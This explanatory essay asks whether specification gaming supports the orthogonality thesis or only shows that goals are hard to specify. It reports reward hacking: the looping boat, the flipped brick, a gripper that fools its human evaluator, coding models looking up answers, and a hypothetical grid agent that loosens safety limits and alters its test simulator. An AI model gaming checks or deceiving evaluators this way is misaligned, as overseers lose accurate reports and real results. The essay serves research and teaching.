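# Does specification gaming show that intelligence and goals are independent, or only that goals are hard to specify?

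## Specification gaming and the claim that any intelligence can have any goal

Specification gaming, also called reward hacking, is behaviour by an AI system that satisfies the literal wording of an objective but not its purpose. The best-known example is a boat in a racing game that circles to collect points and never finishes the race. The orthogonality thesis, or independence claim, is about minds in general. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any goal, so a very intelligent machine might have counting grains of sand as its only goal. People often discuss the two subjects together because a capable system doing something pointless looks like a small example of what Bostrom described. Others think the boat shows only that its objective was badly written, and nothing about intelligence.

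Many of the classic examples come from reinforcement learning, in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent repeatedly observes its situation, acts, and receives a number called the reward. It is not told which actions are right, and the reward for a good action may arrive many steps later. The reward function is the rule that scores the agent's behaviour during training. Training produces a policy, which is the rule the trained agent follows to choose actions.

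Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where each r is the reward at one step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If part of the task never affects these rewards, training doesn't push the policy to do it. The intended goal is what the designers want, whether or not anyone has written it down. Often they can't measure it directly, so they reward a proxy, which is something they can measure, such as a game score or the number of tests a program passes.

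### The boat race

The boat example comes from *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), an OpenAI post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei. They had trained an agent to play the video game CoastRunners. Most players take the aim to be finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route rather than directly for progress around the course. Clark and Amodei assumed that the score would reflect the informal aim, and they included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

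The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass to hit them as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way down the track, but it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players, and higher than it could have scored by completing the course normally.

The intended goal was to win the race, and the proxy was the game's score. The reward function gave points for hitting targets but not for completing the course. The agent learned to circle the lagoon, and it scored higher than human players did.

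Accounts of the case differ on where the reward for hitting targets came from. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a post from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, describes the targets as a shaping reward, meaning an extra reward that designers add along the way to make a task easier to learn. In the original post, the targets are how the game itself keeps score. The difference matters a little for the question of blame. On the original account, OpenAI used the game's existing score rather than writing a clumsy bonus of its own. That score works tolerably well for human players, most of whom would try to finish the race whatever their score.

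Clark and Amodei drew a lesson about design. They wrote that it is often difficult or infeasible to capture exactly what one wants an agent to do, so designers fall back on "imperfect but easily measured proxies". Their suggested remedies all supply information that the score left out. The agent could imitate people playing the game, learn from people's ratings of its attempts, or train on many similar games and infer that the aim of a race is usually to finish. A very small number of ratings might have been enough to stop the circling. They expected problems with these remedies too. An agent trained on racing games in which leaving the road has minor consequences might apply what it learned where the consequences are serious.

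### The flipped brick and the sliding walker

In a second case, researchers made such a mistake in a reward function they wrote themselves. Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, wanted a simulated robot arm to pick up a Lego brick and stack it on another. The obvious reward function gives 1 when the bricks are stacked and 0 otherwise. When both bricks started on the table, the agent learned nothing, because random movement hardly ever produces a stack and so it never received a reward. The researchers therefore rewarded partial progress too, giving 0.125 for bringing the fingers close to the first brick, 0.25 for grasping it and the full 1 only for the finished stack. A program can't observe grasping directly, so they defined it by the brick's height, reasoning that a brick can only be 3 centimetres above the table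 if the arm is holding it.

While Popov and colleagues were designing these rewards, one version calculated the grasping reward from the wrong reference point on the brick, and the agent collected it by flipping the brick over. Krakovna and colleagues explain that the reward depended on the height of the brick's bottom face, which is in the air when the brick is upside down. To prevent this, they point out, a designer would also have to require that the top face be above the bottom one, and that the bottom face line up with the top of the other brick. A designer could easily leave one of these out, since a person asked to stack two bricks wouldn't need to be told them. Popov and colleagues met other surprises, including an agent that wouldn't stack the brick because it would stop receiving the grasping reward before the stacking reward arrived. Their finished policies stacked the bricks in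 95.5 percent of 1,000 trials from random starting positions.

In the third case, the simulated world was more at fault than the reward. A 2019 video by the programmer Code Bullet, which Krakovna and colleagues discuss, shows a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. The designer had assumed something false about the physics, probably without noticing, and the policy exploited the assumption. Krakovna and colleagues think this kind of problem can also occur outside simulators. They imagine a system for directing road traffic whose designers assume that the routing software has no security holes.

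Krakovna and colleagues draw on cases like these to define specification gaming as "behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". An earlier collection, *Specification gaming examples in AI*, used a slightly narrower definition that included only clear hacks and left out solutions that were merely poor. Under both definitions, whether a behaviour counts as specification gaming depends partly on what somebody wanted. Krakovna and colleagues make this point by comparing the flipped brick with Move 37, the move by DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo that astonished experts in its second game against Lee Sedol. Each was a novel way of achieving the stated objective, but the designers wanted only one of them. They concede that there is no objective way to sort such solutions into two kinds, and even the flipped brick is a good result for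 someone who is only testing learning algorithms.

These cases are old, but models still behave this way. Gui (2026) found in *Coding or Cheating?* that nearly all the leading coding models tested tried to look up the answers to hard problems instead of working them out.

### Bostrom's thesis

Four years before the boat example, Bostrom asked a more abstract question about what kinds of mind are possible. He pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, on the other. Each point combines a level of intelligence with a final goal, and his thesis is that an agent could exist at almost any point. In his words, "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." His examples of extreme goals include counting the sand on the island of Boracay, calculating digits of pi forever, and making as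 many paperclips as possible.

In the thesis, Bostrom uses "intelligence" narrowly to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", whether or not the ends are worth having. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way except that he is indifferent to any that will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be a superb planner, and the thesis is only about that kind of skill. He treats morality the same way. Even if there are objective moral facts, and anyone who fully grasps them must be moved by them, an agent might plan brilliantly while lacking the faculty needed to grasp them. A critic who counts good judgement about ends as part of intelligence will reject the thesis as worded, but may still agree with Bostrom about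 what any actual machine would do.

The argument for the thesis is that an intelligent search for the best plan can serve any goal. Bostrom finds further support in David Hume, who held that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. If Hume was right, an agent could learn everything there is to know without acquiring a new final goal. But the thesis could hold even if some beliefs do motivate by themselves, because a strong enough standing desire might override them, or a highly intelligent agent might never come to hold them.

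Bostrom also names some exceptions. A very unintelligent system might be unable to have very complex motives because it would lack the memory to store them. To have any goal at all, an agent may need to connect the goal to how it makes decisions, which takes processing power and perhaps some intelligence. And a mind that can alter itself and urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. These constraints are weak, as he says. The first two limit the goals simple systems can have, and the third rules out a few self-defeating goals. None of them rules out the combination that concerns him most, great intelligence with a goal that people would find worthless.

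The thesis that any intelligence can have any goal is a claim about possibility. Stronger versions concern how much a goal adds to the difficulty of building an agent, how much we can infer about an agent's goals from its intelligence, or whether training can vary intelligence and goals separately.

### The difficulty of specifying a goal

Clark and Amodei were making a different claim, that it is hard to write or teach an objective whose pursuit yields the intended outcome. This can be called the specification-difficulty claim. Designers can teach an objective, instead of writing the reward function by hand, by having people judge the agent's behaviour and training a second model to predict those judgements. The predictions then serve as the reward. Krakovna and colleagues grant that judging an outcome is often easier than describing it, but they report a failure with this method too. An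 agent learning to grasp an object placed its gripper between the object and the camera, so that it appeared to the person watching to be holding the object.

They identify at least three separate difficulties. Designers have to capture the human idea of a task in a reward function, which they failed to do in the brick example. Designers also have to avoid false assumptions about the agent's environment, like those in the walker example. Finally, they have to keep the agent from interfering with the reward itself, since any reward function is stored somewhere, on a computer or in somebody's head, and an agent acting in the real world may be able to reach it.

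Bostrom had already separated this claim from his own in a footnote. The orthogonality thesis, he wrote, implies that most combinations of goal and intelligence are logically possible. It does not imply that giving a superintelligent agent an arbitrary goal, or one that respects human beings, would be easy in practice, even for someone who already knew how to build the intelligence. He called that second problem value loading and referred readers elsewhere for it. The main text does contain one remark on difficulty, within a few pages of the thesis: an AI with a simple goal such as counting sand would be easier to create than one with human-like values.

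### How one story came to serve both claims

The boat makes the two claims easy to confuse, since a small change of wording turns one into the other. The 2016 post is about a "misspecified reward function", which puts the fault with the designers. Clark (2025), in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, described the boat as willing to keep setting itself on fire as long as it obtained "its goal, which was the high score". In this description, the boat has an absurd goal of its own and pursues it with skill. Clark recalls Amodei saying at the time that the boat "explains the safety problem", and Clark sees no difference between the boat and a present-day language model optimizing some confusing reward for helpfulness. Neither remark settles whether the problem is that a skilled agent can have an absurd goal or that designers keep rewarding the wrong thing.

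The philosopher Leonard Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, cites the same OpenAI post in defence of Bostrom. He argues that developers can train a system to excel at almost any reward function. If we treat the reward function as the final goal and skill at collecting reward as intelligence, then the two are independent. The boat that beats human scores by going in circles is an example. This version of the independence claim concerns training. Dung writes that the argument does not show how hard it would be to deliberately design an advanced system with morally appropriate goals.

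Bostrom's paperclip thought experiment has had a similar history. According to *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, an encyclopedia entry on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, it was partly meant to illustrate the orthogonality thesis, the idea that a powerful intelligence could pursue something people consider almost worthless. Many readers instead took it as a story about a machine that is told to make paperclips and does so without limit. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is credited there with first mentioning the idea, has since said that he meant an AI whose designers give it some other goal, but whose internal processes settle on one that looks arbitrary from outside. This could happen even if the goal they specified was sound.

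## Why neither claim implies the other

A boat race with invented numbers helps separate the two claims. Suppose an episode lasts 60 seconds, and the boat needs all 60 to complete the course. Finishing earns 100 points. A loop in a side lagoon takes 4 seconds and earns 10 points, so a boat that only loops completes 15 loops and earns 150 points. A learner that maximizes its score will therefore loop. Then the designers award points only for finishing and change nothing else.

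| Scoring rule (invented) | Points for racing | Points for looping |
|---|---|---|
| 100 for finishing, 10 per loop | 100 | 150 |
| 100 for finishing, nothing per loop | 100 | 0 |

If the same learner starts again under the new rule, it learns to race, provided its random early moves sometimes take it to the finish. Otherwise it has no reward to learn from. The designers could also have kept the loop points and raised the prize for finishing to more than 150.

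Only the scoring changed, so the first failure came from the scoring. This weakly supports the claim that goals are hard to specify, since the scoring was so easy to fix. The same learner can also pick up either of two behaviours, depending on what the designers reward. If those behaviours count as goals, one learner can have a small range of goals at roughly the same level of skill. Whether this supports the independence claim depends on which version of that claim is meant.

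### Four versions of the independence claim

The possibility version holds that an agent could have almost any combination of intelligence and goal. Bostrom stated this version, and Armstrong defends it at length in *General Purpose Intelligence*. Armstrong concedes that the thesis is false if taken literally. Like Bostrom, he excludes self-defeating goals, and he also excludes goals so complex that an agent would need twenty years to check what it wanted. He argues that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any other goal.

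Armstrong's argument begins with AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent that maximizes whatever reward signal it receives. No computer could run AIXI, but any measurable goal can be turned into a reward signal, so in theory there is an extremely intelligent agent for each such goal. To extend this to machines that could physically exist, Armstrong imagines an AIXI-like being with some goal G that tries to design the best real machine for achieving G. If it succeeds, that machine is an intelligent agent with goal G. Anyone who denies the thesis has to say that, for some G, this designer would fail, a human society with a million years and huge resources would also fail, and no course of reinforcement learning or evolution could ever produce such an agent.

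For machines that people might build, Armstrong points to the range of human motives, which includes those of saints, serial killers and foot fetishists, and suggests ways to widen it. One is to combine two programs. The first is simple and only checks progress towards a measurable goal. The second is intelligent, and its main goal is its own survival. The first punishes the second when progress stalls, so the combination pursues the simple program's goal intelligently, much as a person at gunpoint will work hard at a task they don't care about.

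He argues similarly about superintelligence. Suppose someone builds an oracle, a superintelligent system that does nothing but answer questions accurately. A human-level machine with goal G could ask it what each possible action would lead to, and choose the action that served G best. Together they would be a superintelligent agent with goal G. So anyone who thinks no superintelligence could have goal G must also think that nobody can build an oracle.

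Armstrong aims these arguments mainly at what he calls convergence, the idea that every superintelligence people design would have one of a small set of goals. He thinks they are weaker against incompleteness, the idea that some large categories of goals are out of reach. He also says the arguments make the thesis more likely for agents people could build but don't prove it.

Some pairings of intelligence and goal might be possible only in unusual circumstances. For example, a highly intelligent machine might keep wanting paperclips only if its designers had damaged its ability to reflect, so that it never noticed how pointless paperclips are. Yudkowsky's *Orthogonality Thesis* distinguishes a weak form of the thesis, which says only that such pairings are possible, from a strong form, which denies that any such handicap is needed. According to the strong form, an agent with a given goal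 need be no harder to build or run than the goal is to achieve.

Yudkowsky supports the no-extra-difficulty version by imagining aliens who pay a fortune for every paperclip. People would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many, and they would still eat and do whatever scientific research helped. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake would face the same questions about how many paperclips each plan would yield and how to find a plan that yields a lot. Yudkowsky concludes that it could answer them at least as well as the paid humans. This version would be false if the agent had some further difficulty that the humans didn't, such as trouble keeping its goal while it rewrote its own code.

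Even the strong form doesn't imply that every design suits every goal. Yudkowsky's example is AIXI-tl, a computable relative of AIXI. It can optimize only direct functions of its sensory data, such as a reward signal, so it would be hard to give it the goal of creating large diamonds.

Bennett (2025), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and the Orthogonality Thesis*, objects that a body is biased towards some goals over others, so intelligence, embodiment and goals are not independent. If he is right, some goals will be harder than others for a machine whose body is already fixed. That is a problem for the no-extra-difficulty version if it is meant to cover every machine, but less of a problem for Yudkowsky's wording, which lets the designer choose the body too.

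The statistical version is the claim that knowing how intelligent an agent is gives you almost no information about its goals. People sometimes read this into the word "orthogonal", which can suggest that two things are uncorrelated. Armstrong comes close to stating it when he writes that high intelligence "provides extremely little constraint on what final goals an agent could have". The word "could" makes this a claim about possibility, but a reader can easily take it as one about likelihood. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) similarly states that there is no "intrinsic relationship" between intelligence and final goals, but explains this as meaning that high capability doesn't guarantee any particular goal, which is also weaker than the statistical version.

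People who argue that a superintelligent machine will almost certainly have a bad goal, and not just that it could, usually reason that the space of possible goals is enormous and that the goals that leave room for human beings take up a tiny part of it. This follows only if the goals of actual machines are something like a random draw from that space. Developers aim at particular goals, even if they aim badly, and most of them would like their machines not to kill anyone. Bostrom himself says that simple goals are easier to build in, which makes some goals more likely than others. He also suggests predicting a machine's goals from what its designers want and how competent they are or, if it is a copy of a human brain, from the motives of the person copied.

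In any case, the statistical version wouldn't justify the alarming conclusion, because it implies only that the mix of goals is about the same at every level of intelligence. If nine in ten weak systems had harmless goals, about nine in ten powerful ones would too.

Finally, the training version is the claim that developers can vary the process that makes a system capable separately from the process that gives it goals. Dung supports this version by arguing that developers can train a system to excel at almost any reward function. Armstrong's nearest claim is that if people can construct superintelligent AIs at all, there is extremely little constraint on the goals those AIs could have. But his claim covers every method of construction, including evolution and the copying of human brains, and he declines to argue that intelligence and goals vary freely "in any dynamical sense". An agent might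 be possible in principle even if no practical training method would ever produce it. Critics of the training version add that training may form skills and goals together.

The invented boat example is relevant to the training version, but only for one simple learner and two goals. It adds very little to the possibility version, since nobody doubts that a weak program can learn either to race or to loop.

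Armstrong thinks that for designers the thesis is mainly a warning that high intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals. He also mentions that designers may give a machine exactly the goals they chose and realise only later that they wanted different ones. How often that would happen is a question about specification, and the answer doesn't follow from any of the four versions.

### When a higher score can mean a worse result

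Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made part of the specification problem precise. They compare a true reward function, which expresses what the designer wants, with a proxy. Let J₁(π) be the expected total reward of a policy π under the true reward function, and J₂(π) the same under the proxy. The two reward functions are hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

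J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In other words, a learner that moved from π′ to π would raise its score while doing a worse job. The boat's original scoring is hackable in this sense, because looping earns 150 points and racing earns 100, but the designers prefer racing. If racing and looping are the only two policies, awarding points only for finishing makes the proxy unhackable.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the owner rewards it only for the attic, cleaning the attic scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, even though those two are worth 2 to the owner, so this proxy reward is hackable. If the owner rewards the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, the proxy is unhackable. It can give two sets of rooms the same score when one is worth more, but it never gives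 the higher score to the set that is worth less.

This holds as long as the robot either definitely cleans a room or definitely doesn't. If it can also act at random, the proxy becomes hackable. A robot that cleans only the attic, and does so half the time, scores 0.5 on average and is worth 0.5 to the owner. A robot that always cleans the kitchen and nothing else scores 0 and is worth 1. The first robot scores higher even though it is worth less to the owner.

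The main theorem shows that this is the general case. It covers environments with finitely many situations and actions, and all stochastic policies, which may choose between actions with any probabilities. Across these policies, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all the policies in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same value. So any proxy that gives policies different values but doesn't exactly reproduce the designer's ranking is hackable.

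The reason is geometrical. A policy can be described by how often it chooses each action in each situation, with later choices given less weight. Its value is the sum of these counts, each multiplied by the reward for that action. The counts make each policy a point in a space with one dimension for each combination of situation and action, and each reward function defines a direction in which value rises steadily. If two reward functions have different directions, value rises under one and falls under the other along some path. With stochastic policies, a small step along that path is possible because a designer can always adjust the probabilities slightly. The policies at either end of the step are a hackable pair. No such step exists if the two directions are effectively the same.

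It doesn't help to consider only policies that come close to the best possible score, or only policies that are almost deterministic, because both sets still allow small changes to a policy. But for any finite set of policies, such as the set of all deterministic policies, Skalse and colleagues prove that there is always a useful unhackable proxy that ranks the policies differently from the true reward.

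*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves the main theorem again by a more general method. It also adds a missing condition to the result for finite sets: the points that represent the policies must not all lie on one line. Two points always lie on a line, so the condition fails if the boat can only race or loop. The score then has to rank racing and looping in the same order as the designers do, in the opposite order, or equally.

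When more policies are available, even the repaired scoring fails if the designers care about something besides finishing. Suppose they prefer a boat that races cleanly and finishes 90 percent of the time to one that always finishes because it rams its rivals. A score that rewards only finishing ranks the ramming boat higher, with an average of 100 points to the clean boat's 90.

The theorem doesn't show that a learner will find these failures in training. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and say that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked. A proxy counts as hackable even if the two policies differ only slightly in value, or if the learner would never come across the better one. In their example, an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change.

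*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates a later definition by Laidlaw and colleagues that is closer to the practical worry. It covers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under some reference policy. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that scores best on it does worse on the true reward than the reference policy does, so small disagreements elsewhere in the ranking no longer make a proxy hackable.

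The theorem also does not establish how hard it is to write down the true reward function. In chess, the rules define winning exactly, so a designer who wants a program that wins needs no rough substitute for that goal. The specification-difficulty claim also requires the premise that what people want from many tasks is too complicated to state or teach in full.

### How much a designer would have to convey

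In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) try to quantify that premise. They study objectives that score outcomes and ignore how the agent brought them about. The designer supplies information about what they want, and the agent receives a proxy based on it. The agent then learns how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. They ask how many bits of information about the designer's wishes the proxy must contain for the result to be safe.

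They define catastrophe by comparing a robot that lacks competence with one that lacks the right goal. A humanoid robot running an untrained neural network falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot maximizing a random reward function would do everything in its power to reach outcomes that they say "may look nothing like the world as we know it". Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold somewhere between the two, so in this model the danger comes from competence.

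Their main theorem says that a proxy whose expected performance stays above the threshold must contain at least

(1/p) × D(V ‖ b)

bits of information about the designer's wishes. Here V is the safety threshold, and b is roughly the performance to expect from an agent that maximizes an uninformed reward function. D measures how far apart these two values are, and equals V log(V/b) + (1 − V) log((1 − V)/(1 − b)). The number p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome, averaged over the environments it might face, for whichever outcome makes this chance greatest.

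The factor D grows with the information needed to pick out one safe outcome. That outcome may be unattainable, so the designer needs a list of alternatives, and the factor 1/p is roughly how long the list must be.

Marklund and colleagues apply this to a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. Its proxy is based on the number of power outages and whether the code passes simulation tests. Most outages happen because sensors trigger a protective shutdown, so the agent loosens the safety limits and alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. A designer could forbid either trick after thinking of it, but there are too many possible tricks to list in advance. Marklund and colleagues estimate that describing a single outcome might take terabytes, and that a sufficient list might contain millions or billions of outcomes.

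This estimate is much less secure than the theorem. D measures the information needed to find some safe outcome, which may be far less than the information needed to describe one completely. With invented values of 0.5 for V, 0.001 for b and one in a million for p, D is about 4 bits and the bound is about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which a designer could easily supply. The requirement becomes impractical only if safe outcomes are extraordinarily rare or any particular outcome is extraordinarily hard to bring about, and Marklund and colleagues don't measure either for a real system.

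The theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. A second theorem relaxes this by letting outcomes within a group share a value, but an agent still can't generalize from one group to the next. Human preferences are probably more regular than that. Someone who learns that people dislike one blackout can guess how they will feel about another, and perhaps about a burst water main.

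Another of their results is more hopeful. Under a mild condition, there is always some proxy that improves on the harmless baseline if the agent optimizes it gently enough, however little information the designer supplies.

Other formal work also finds that proxies can fail badly. According to Skalse and colleagues, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed that a proxy that leaves out some of the features people care about can drive true reward arbitrarily low, under assumptions about diminishing returns and rising costs. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) gives a condition under which some proxies are catastrophic even though they include every feature.

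None of this is evidence for the independence claim. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) summarizes the formal literature as finding that the gap between proxy and true quality is a property of the proxy, whatever the optimizer intends. Marklund and colleagues assume an agent that maximizes the reward function it receives, however capable it is, which is close to assuming the training version of that claim. If all capable minds ended up with the same goal regardless of their designers, the theorem would still be correct, but it wouldn't describe any capable machine.

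### Four possible worlds

The independence claim may be true or false, and specification may be easy or hard. All four combinations are conceivable.

All four versions of the independence claim can be true while the specification-difficulty claim is false. This would be so in a world where any goal can go with any level of intelligence and designers can reliably turn what they want into an objective. A charity could build a charitable machine, and an eccentric could build one that counts sand. The main danger would be that some people want terrible things, since specification gaming would be rare and soon fixed.

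The more familiar worry is about a world where the independence claim is true and specification is hard. A machine that does what people want is possible, but designers keep building machines that do something slightly different. If the model of Marklund and colleagues is right, the difference matters more as the machines become more capable. Yudkowsky uses the independence claim to argue that people in such a world can build a nice AI, but that an AI that comes out wrong will not become nice on its own.

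The claim could also be false in a way that made specification easy. Suppose that every sufficiently intelligent mind comes to value all sentient life, even if its designers told it to make paperclips. Yudkowsky calls theses of this kind "inevitablist". Well-meaning designers would need only a rough objective, because a capable machine would disregard its flaws. A weak system such as the boat might still chase points, but gaming would disappear as systems improved. Specification would be easy only for designers whose aims matched the common goal, which would exclude the one who wanted sand counted.

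Finally, suppose that all capable minds converge on one goal, such as survival, and that no designer can install another. Even if a designer wrote a perfect objective, the machine would abandon it once it became capable enough. The objective in this case is impossible to teach rather than hard to write, though human wishes could also be hard to write down.

This would look much like a specification problem from outside, since designers would keep asking for one thing and getting another. But all four versions of the independence claim would be false for capable machines. So a long record of machines not doing what people wanted wouldn't show that intelligence can go with any goal. It wouldn't show convergence either because, as Armstrong points out, accidents and faulty implementation might just as well give machines a wider range of goals than anyone had intended.

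In a less extreme version of this last world, only some goals may survive when a powerful system reflects on itself and retrains. Yudkowsky attributes this suggestion to the AI researcher Paul Christiano. The surviving goals might be limited to direct functions of the system's sense data, because it could properly supervise only those during retraining. A designer could then give a machine the lasting goal of raising a number on a sensor, but perhaps not the goal of looking after people. This would be a case of Armstrong's incompleteness. Christiano doesn't think it is the most likely possibility, but he gives it significant weight.

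Goals could also converge without any mind discovering that its old goal was foolish. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, describe how bargaining might cause this. Suppose a machine promises to reward Alice if she treats it well. Once she has done so, it gains nothing by rewarding her. Alice foresees this and treats it badly. If the machine could visibly change itself to hate breaking promises, she would treat it well, and it would get more of what it originally wanted. The machine therefore has a reason, under its current goals, to change them.

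This works only if the machine cares how others treat it and those others can at least partly observe its goals. A machine far more powerful than everyone else would have no such reason to change its goals. But Miller and colleagues think that if many evenly matched machines were competing to survive, each would keep giving up a little more of its original goal until all the survivors wanted almost the same thing.

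They distinguish a strong form of the thesis, on which almost any intelligence can go with almost any goal in every environment, from a weak form, on which each pairing is possible in some environment. Yudkowsky's strong and weak forms differ over whether a goal adds extra difficulty to building an agent. Their scenario counts only against the strong form. In a crowded world of competing machines, the statistical version would be false, since anyone who knew that a machine had survived at that level could guess most of its goals. The possibility version would be unaffected, and the machine in their story starts out caring only about paperclips.

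## The view that gaming is evidence for independence

Gaming may support at least one version of the independence claim if designers can give the same learner different goals by changing what they reward. Dung argues for this in a short section near the end of *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*. Most of the paper answers critics of Bostrom, including those who think a mind with great moral knowledge would act on it. Dung thinks critics need to show specifically that an agent can't have or learn certain problem-solving abilities unless it has particular final goals. He then gives some evidence against this from AI research. In a summary for the blog New Work in Philosophy, Dung calls this evidence only "tentative positive reasons".

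Dung doesn't number his steps, but the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Developers can train a reinforcement learning system to become excellent at maximizing more or less any reward function.
2. On a modest notion of what a goal is, the reward function determines the trained system's final goal.
3. So a system's skill and its final goal can vary separately, at least if developers train it this way.
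4. Systems that skilfully collect reward for pointless behaviour, such as the boat circling the lagoon, illustrate this.

He concludes that there is some reason to expect the same of a superintelligence, provided that developers create it by reinforcement learning too.

### What gaming adds to ordinary success

The first three steps don't mention gaming, and ordinary successes support them too. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself, became superhuman at Go because its designers rewarded it for winning. But they also wanted it to win, and winning is a sensible goal in Go. Someone who believes that competence depends on having a worthwhile goal, or on designers who know what they want, can easily explain AlphaZero's success.

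The boat is harder for them to explain. Its designers wanted it to race. Instead it circled a lagoon while on fire, which nobody wanted, and still outscored human players. Neither the designers' wishes nor any sense in the goal itself can explain its skill at collecting points.

In *Current cases of AI misalignment and their implications for future risks*, Dung (2023) considers whether the boat was simply bad at racing. He compares it with a crude chess program that loses to mediocre opponents, which we would naturally describe as trying to win and failing. The boat is harder to describe that way, because racing round the course is easier than finding the exact movements that earn the most points in the lagoon. People can race the course but can't match those movements. Dung adds that a weaker agent might have missed the loop and raced as intended, in which case the boat did worse by its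 designers' standards because it was more capable. He gives no example of a weaker agent that did race in this game, and such an agent might well have neither raced nor found the loop.

Dung also imagines the targets moved so that the highest-scoring route finishes the race, but not in the fastest way. The agent would still be maximizing the score, but an observer would probably attribute its slow finish to mediocre driving. In the actual game, the agent scored highly without finishing the race, so anyone watching could tell that its training had rewarded the score.

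A designer can also separate skill from worthwhile goals on purpose. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes imagines training a system like AlphaZero on the board game Reversi with the rewards reversed, so that it receives +1 for losing and −1 for winning. He argues that if the normal version would become superhuman at Reversi, this one would become superhuman at losing. This comparison is cleaner than the boat example because only the sign of the reward changes. But here the designer wants the odd result, so a critic could still attribute the competence to somebody's wishes. The boat example rules out that objection, but this advantage is small because hardly anyone thinks a learning algorithm works better when its programmer approves of the outcome.

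Gaming cases are also a biased sample. People collect them because a system did something clever, so they are poor evidence of how often a badly chosen reward produces any competence.

### Whether almost any reward will do

Dung concedes in a footnote that the reward must not be too sparse, meaning too rarely received. Popov and colleagues' robot arm, for example, learned nothing when only a finished stack of bricks earned a reward. Similarly, an agent rewarded only for guessing the right six-digit code would need a million random guesses on average to earn its first reward, and until then it would have nothing to learn from.

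AlphaZero also received its reward late. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) describes the reward as 0 until the final step of the game, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. This was enough because AlphaZero played against itself. Even when both sides played badly, one of them won, so AlphaZero could learn from almost every game. Sparsity therefore depends more on whether an agent's early, clumsy attempts ever earn different rewards than on how long the agent waits for them.

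This exception only slightly weakens the independence claim, because it rules out goals by how often they provide feedback, which has no obvious connection with whether they are worth pursuing. An agent that counts grains of sand could receive a reward for every grain, while one that is supposed to bring about a just society might wait decades for its first. Developers can add rewards for partial progress, but this is how Popov and colleagues ended up rewarding a robot for flipping a brick. So the exception also helps to explain why goals are hard to specify.

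Rewards can also be too easy to earn, a problem Dung doesn't discuss. Suppose the boat received a point every second whatever it did. Every policy would earn the maximum, and training would produce no skill. If the boat received points only for staying at the starting line, it would learn to stay there. In both cases the system would maximize its reward function without being intelligent in any useful sense. The first premise supports the independence claim only if a wide range of goals are hard enough that a system must become capable to pursue them well. How hard a goal is depends on the environment as well as the reward.

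### What changes when the reward changes

For the second premise, Dung borrows a modest notion of goals from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A system has a goal if attributing that goal to it helps us predict, understand or control its behaviour. Such an attribution usually helps when the system seeks certain states in many situations and keeps seeking them when disturbed. Dung thinks the same notion can apply to present systems and to a future superintelligence. The argument needs this, because we could infer little about a superintelligence with a goal in a rich sense from a boat with a goal only in a very thin sense. Critics dispute whether reward determines a goal even in the modest sense.

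The third premise depends on what counts as skill. Dung equates intelligence with a system's skill at maximizing its own reward, and this skill changes when the reward does. Byrnes's two Reversi players would each be very good at one game and, if they kept playing as they had learned to, very bad at the other. Their designers would have used the same learning algorithm to produce two different skills, rather than giving one skill a new goal.

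The Reversi players are enough to support the training version of the independence claim, if it means only that one training method can produce competent systems with different goals. But Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean a more general skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. The Reversi players don't show that anyone could change the goal of a finished system that has this skill.

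Some designs would make it easy to give a system a new goal. In *Orthogonality is expensive* (2023), the AI researcher Beren Millidge describes a system with three separate parts: a world model, a planner and a reward function. The planner uses the world model to predict what each action would lead to, and the reward function to rank the results. Its designers could replace only the reward function, and the system would then plan for the new goal.

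A policy that maps situations directly to actions has no such separate parts. An Effective Altruism Forum summary of Millidge's argument, also called *Orthogonality is expensive*, explains why developers might still prefer one. Most of the computation needed to work out what to do happens during training, so the system can then act without searching through possible plans. It also doesn't need to learn anything irrelevant to its reward. A boat trained to loop might have learned nothing useful about the rest of the course, and its designers would have to teach it much more than a new goal if they later wanted it to race. On this view, fully separating intelligence and goals is possible but requires a lot of extra computation and learning, so designers would usually settle for something less general.

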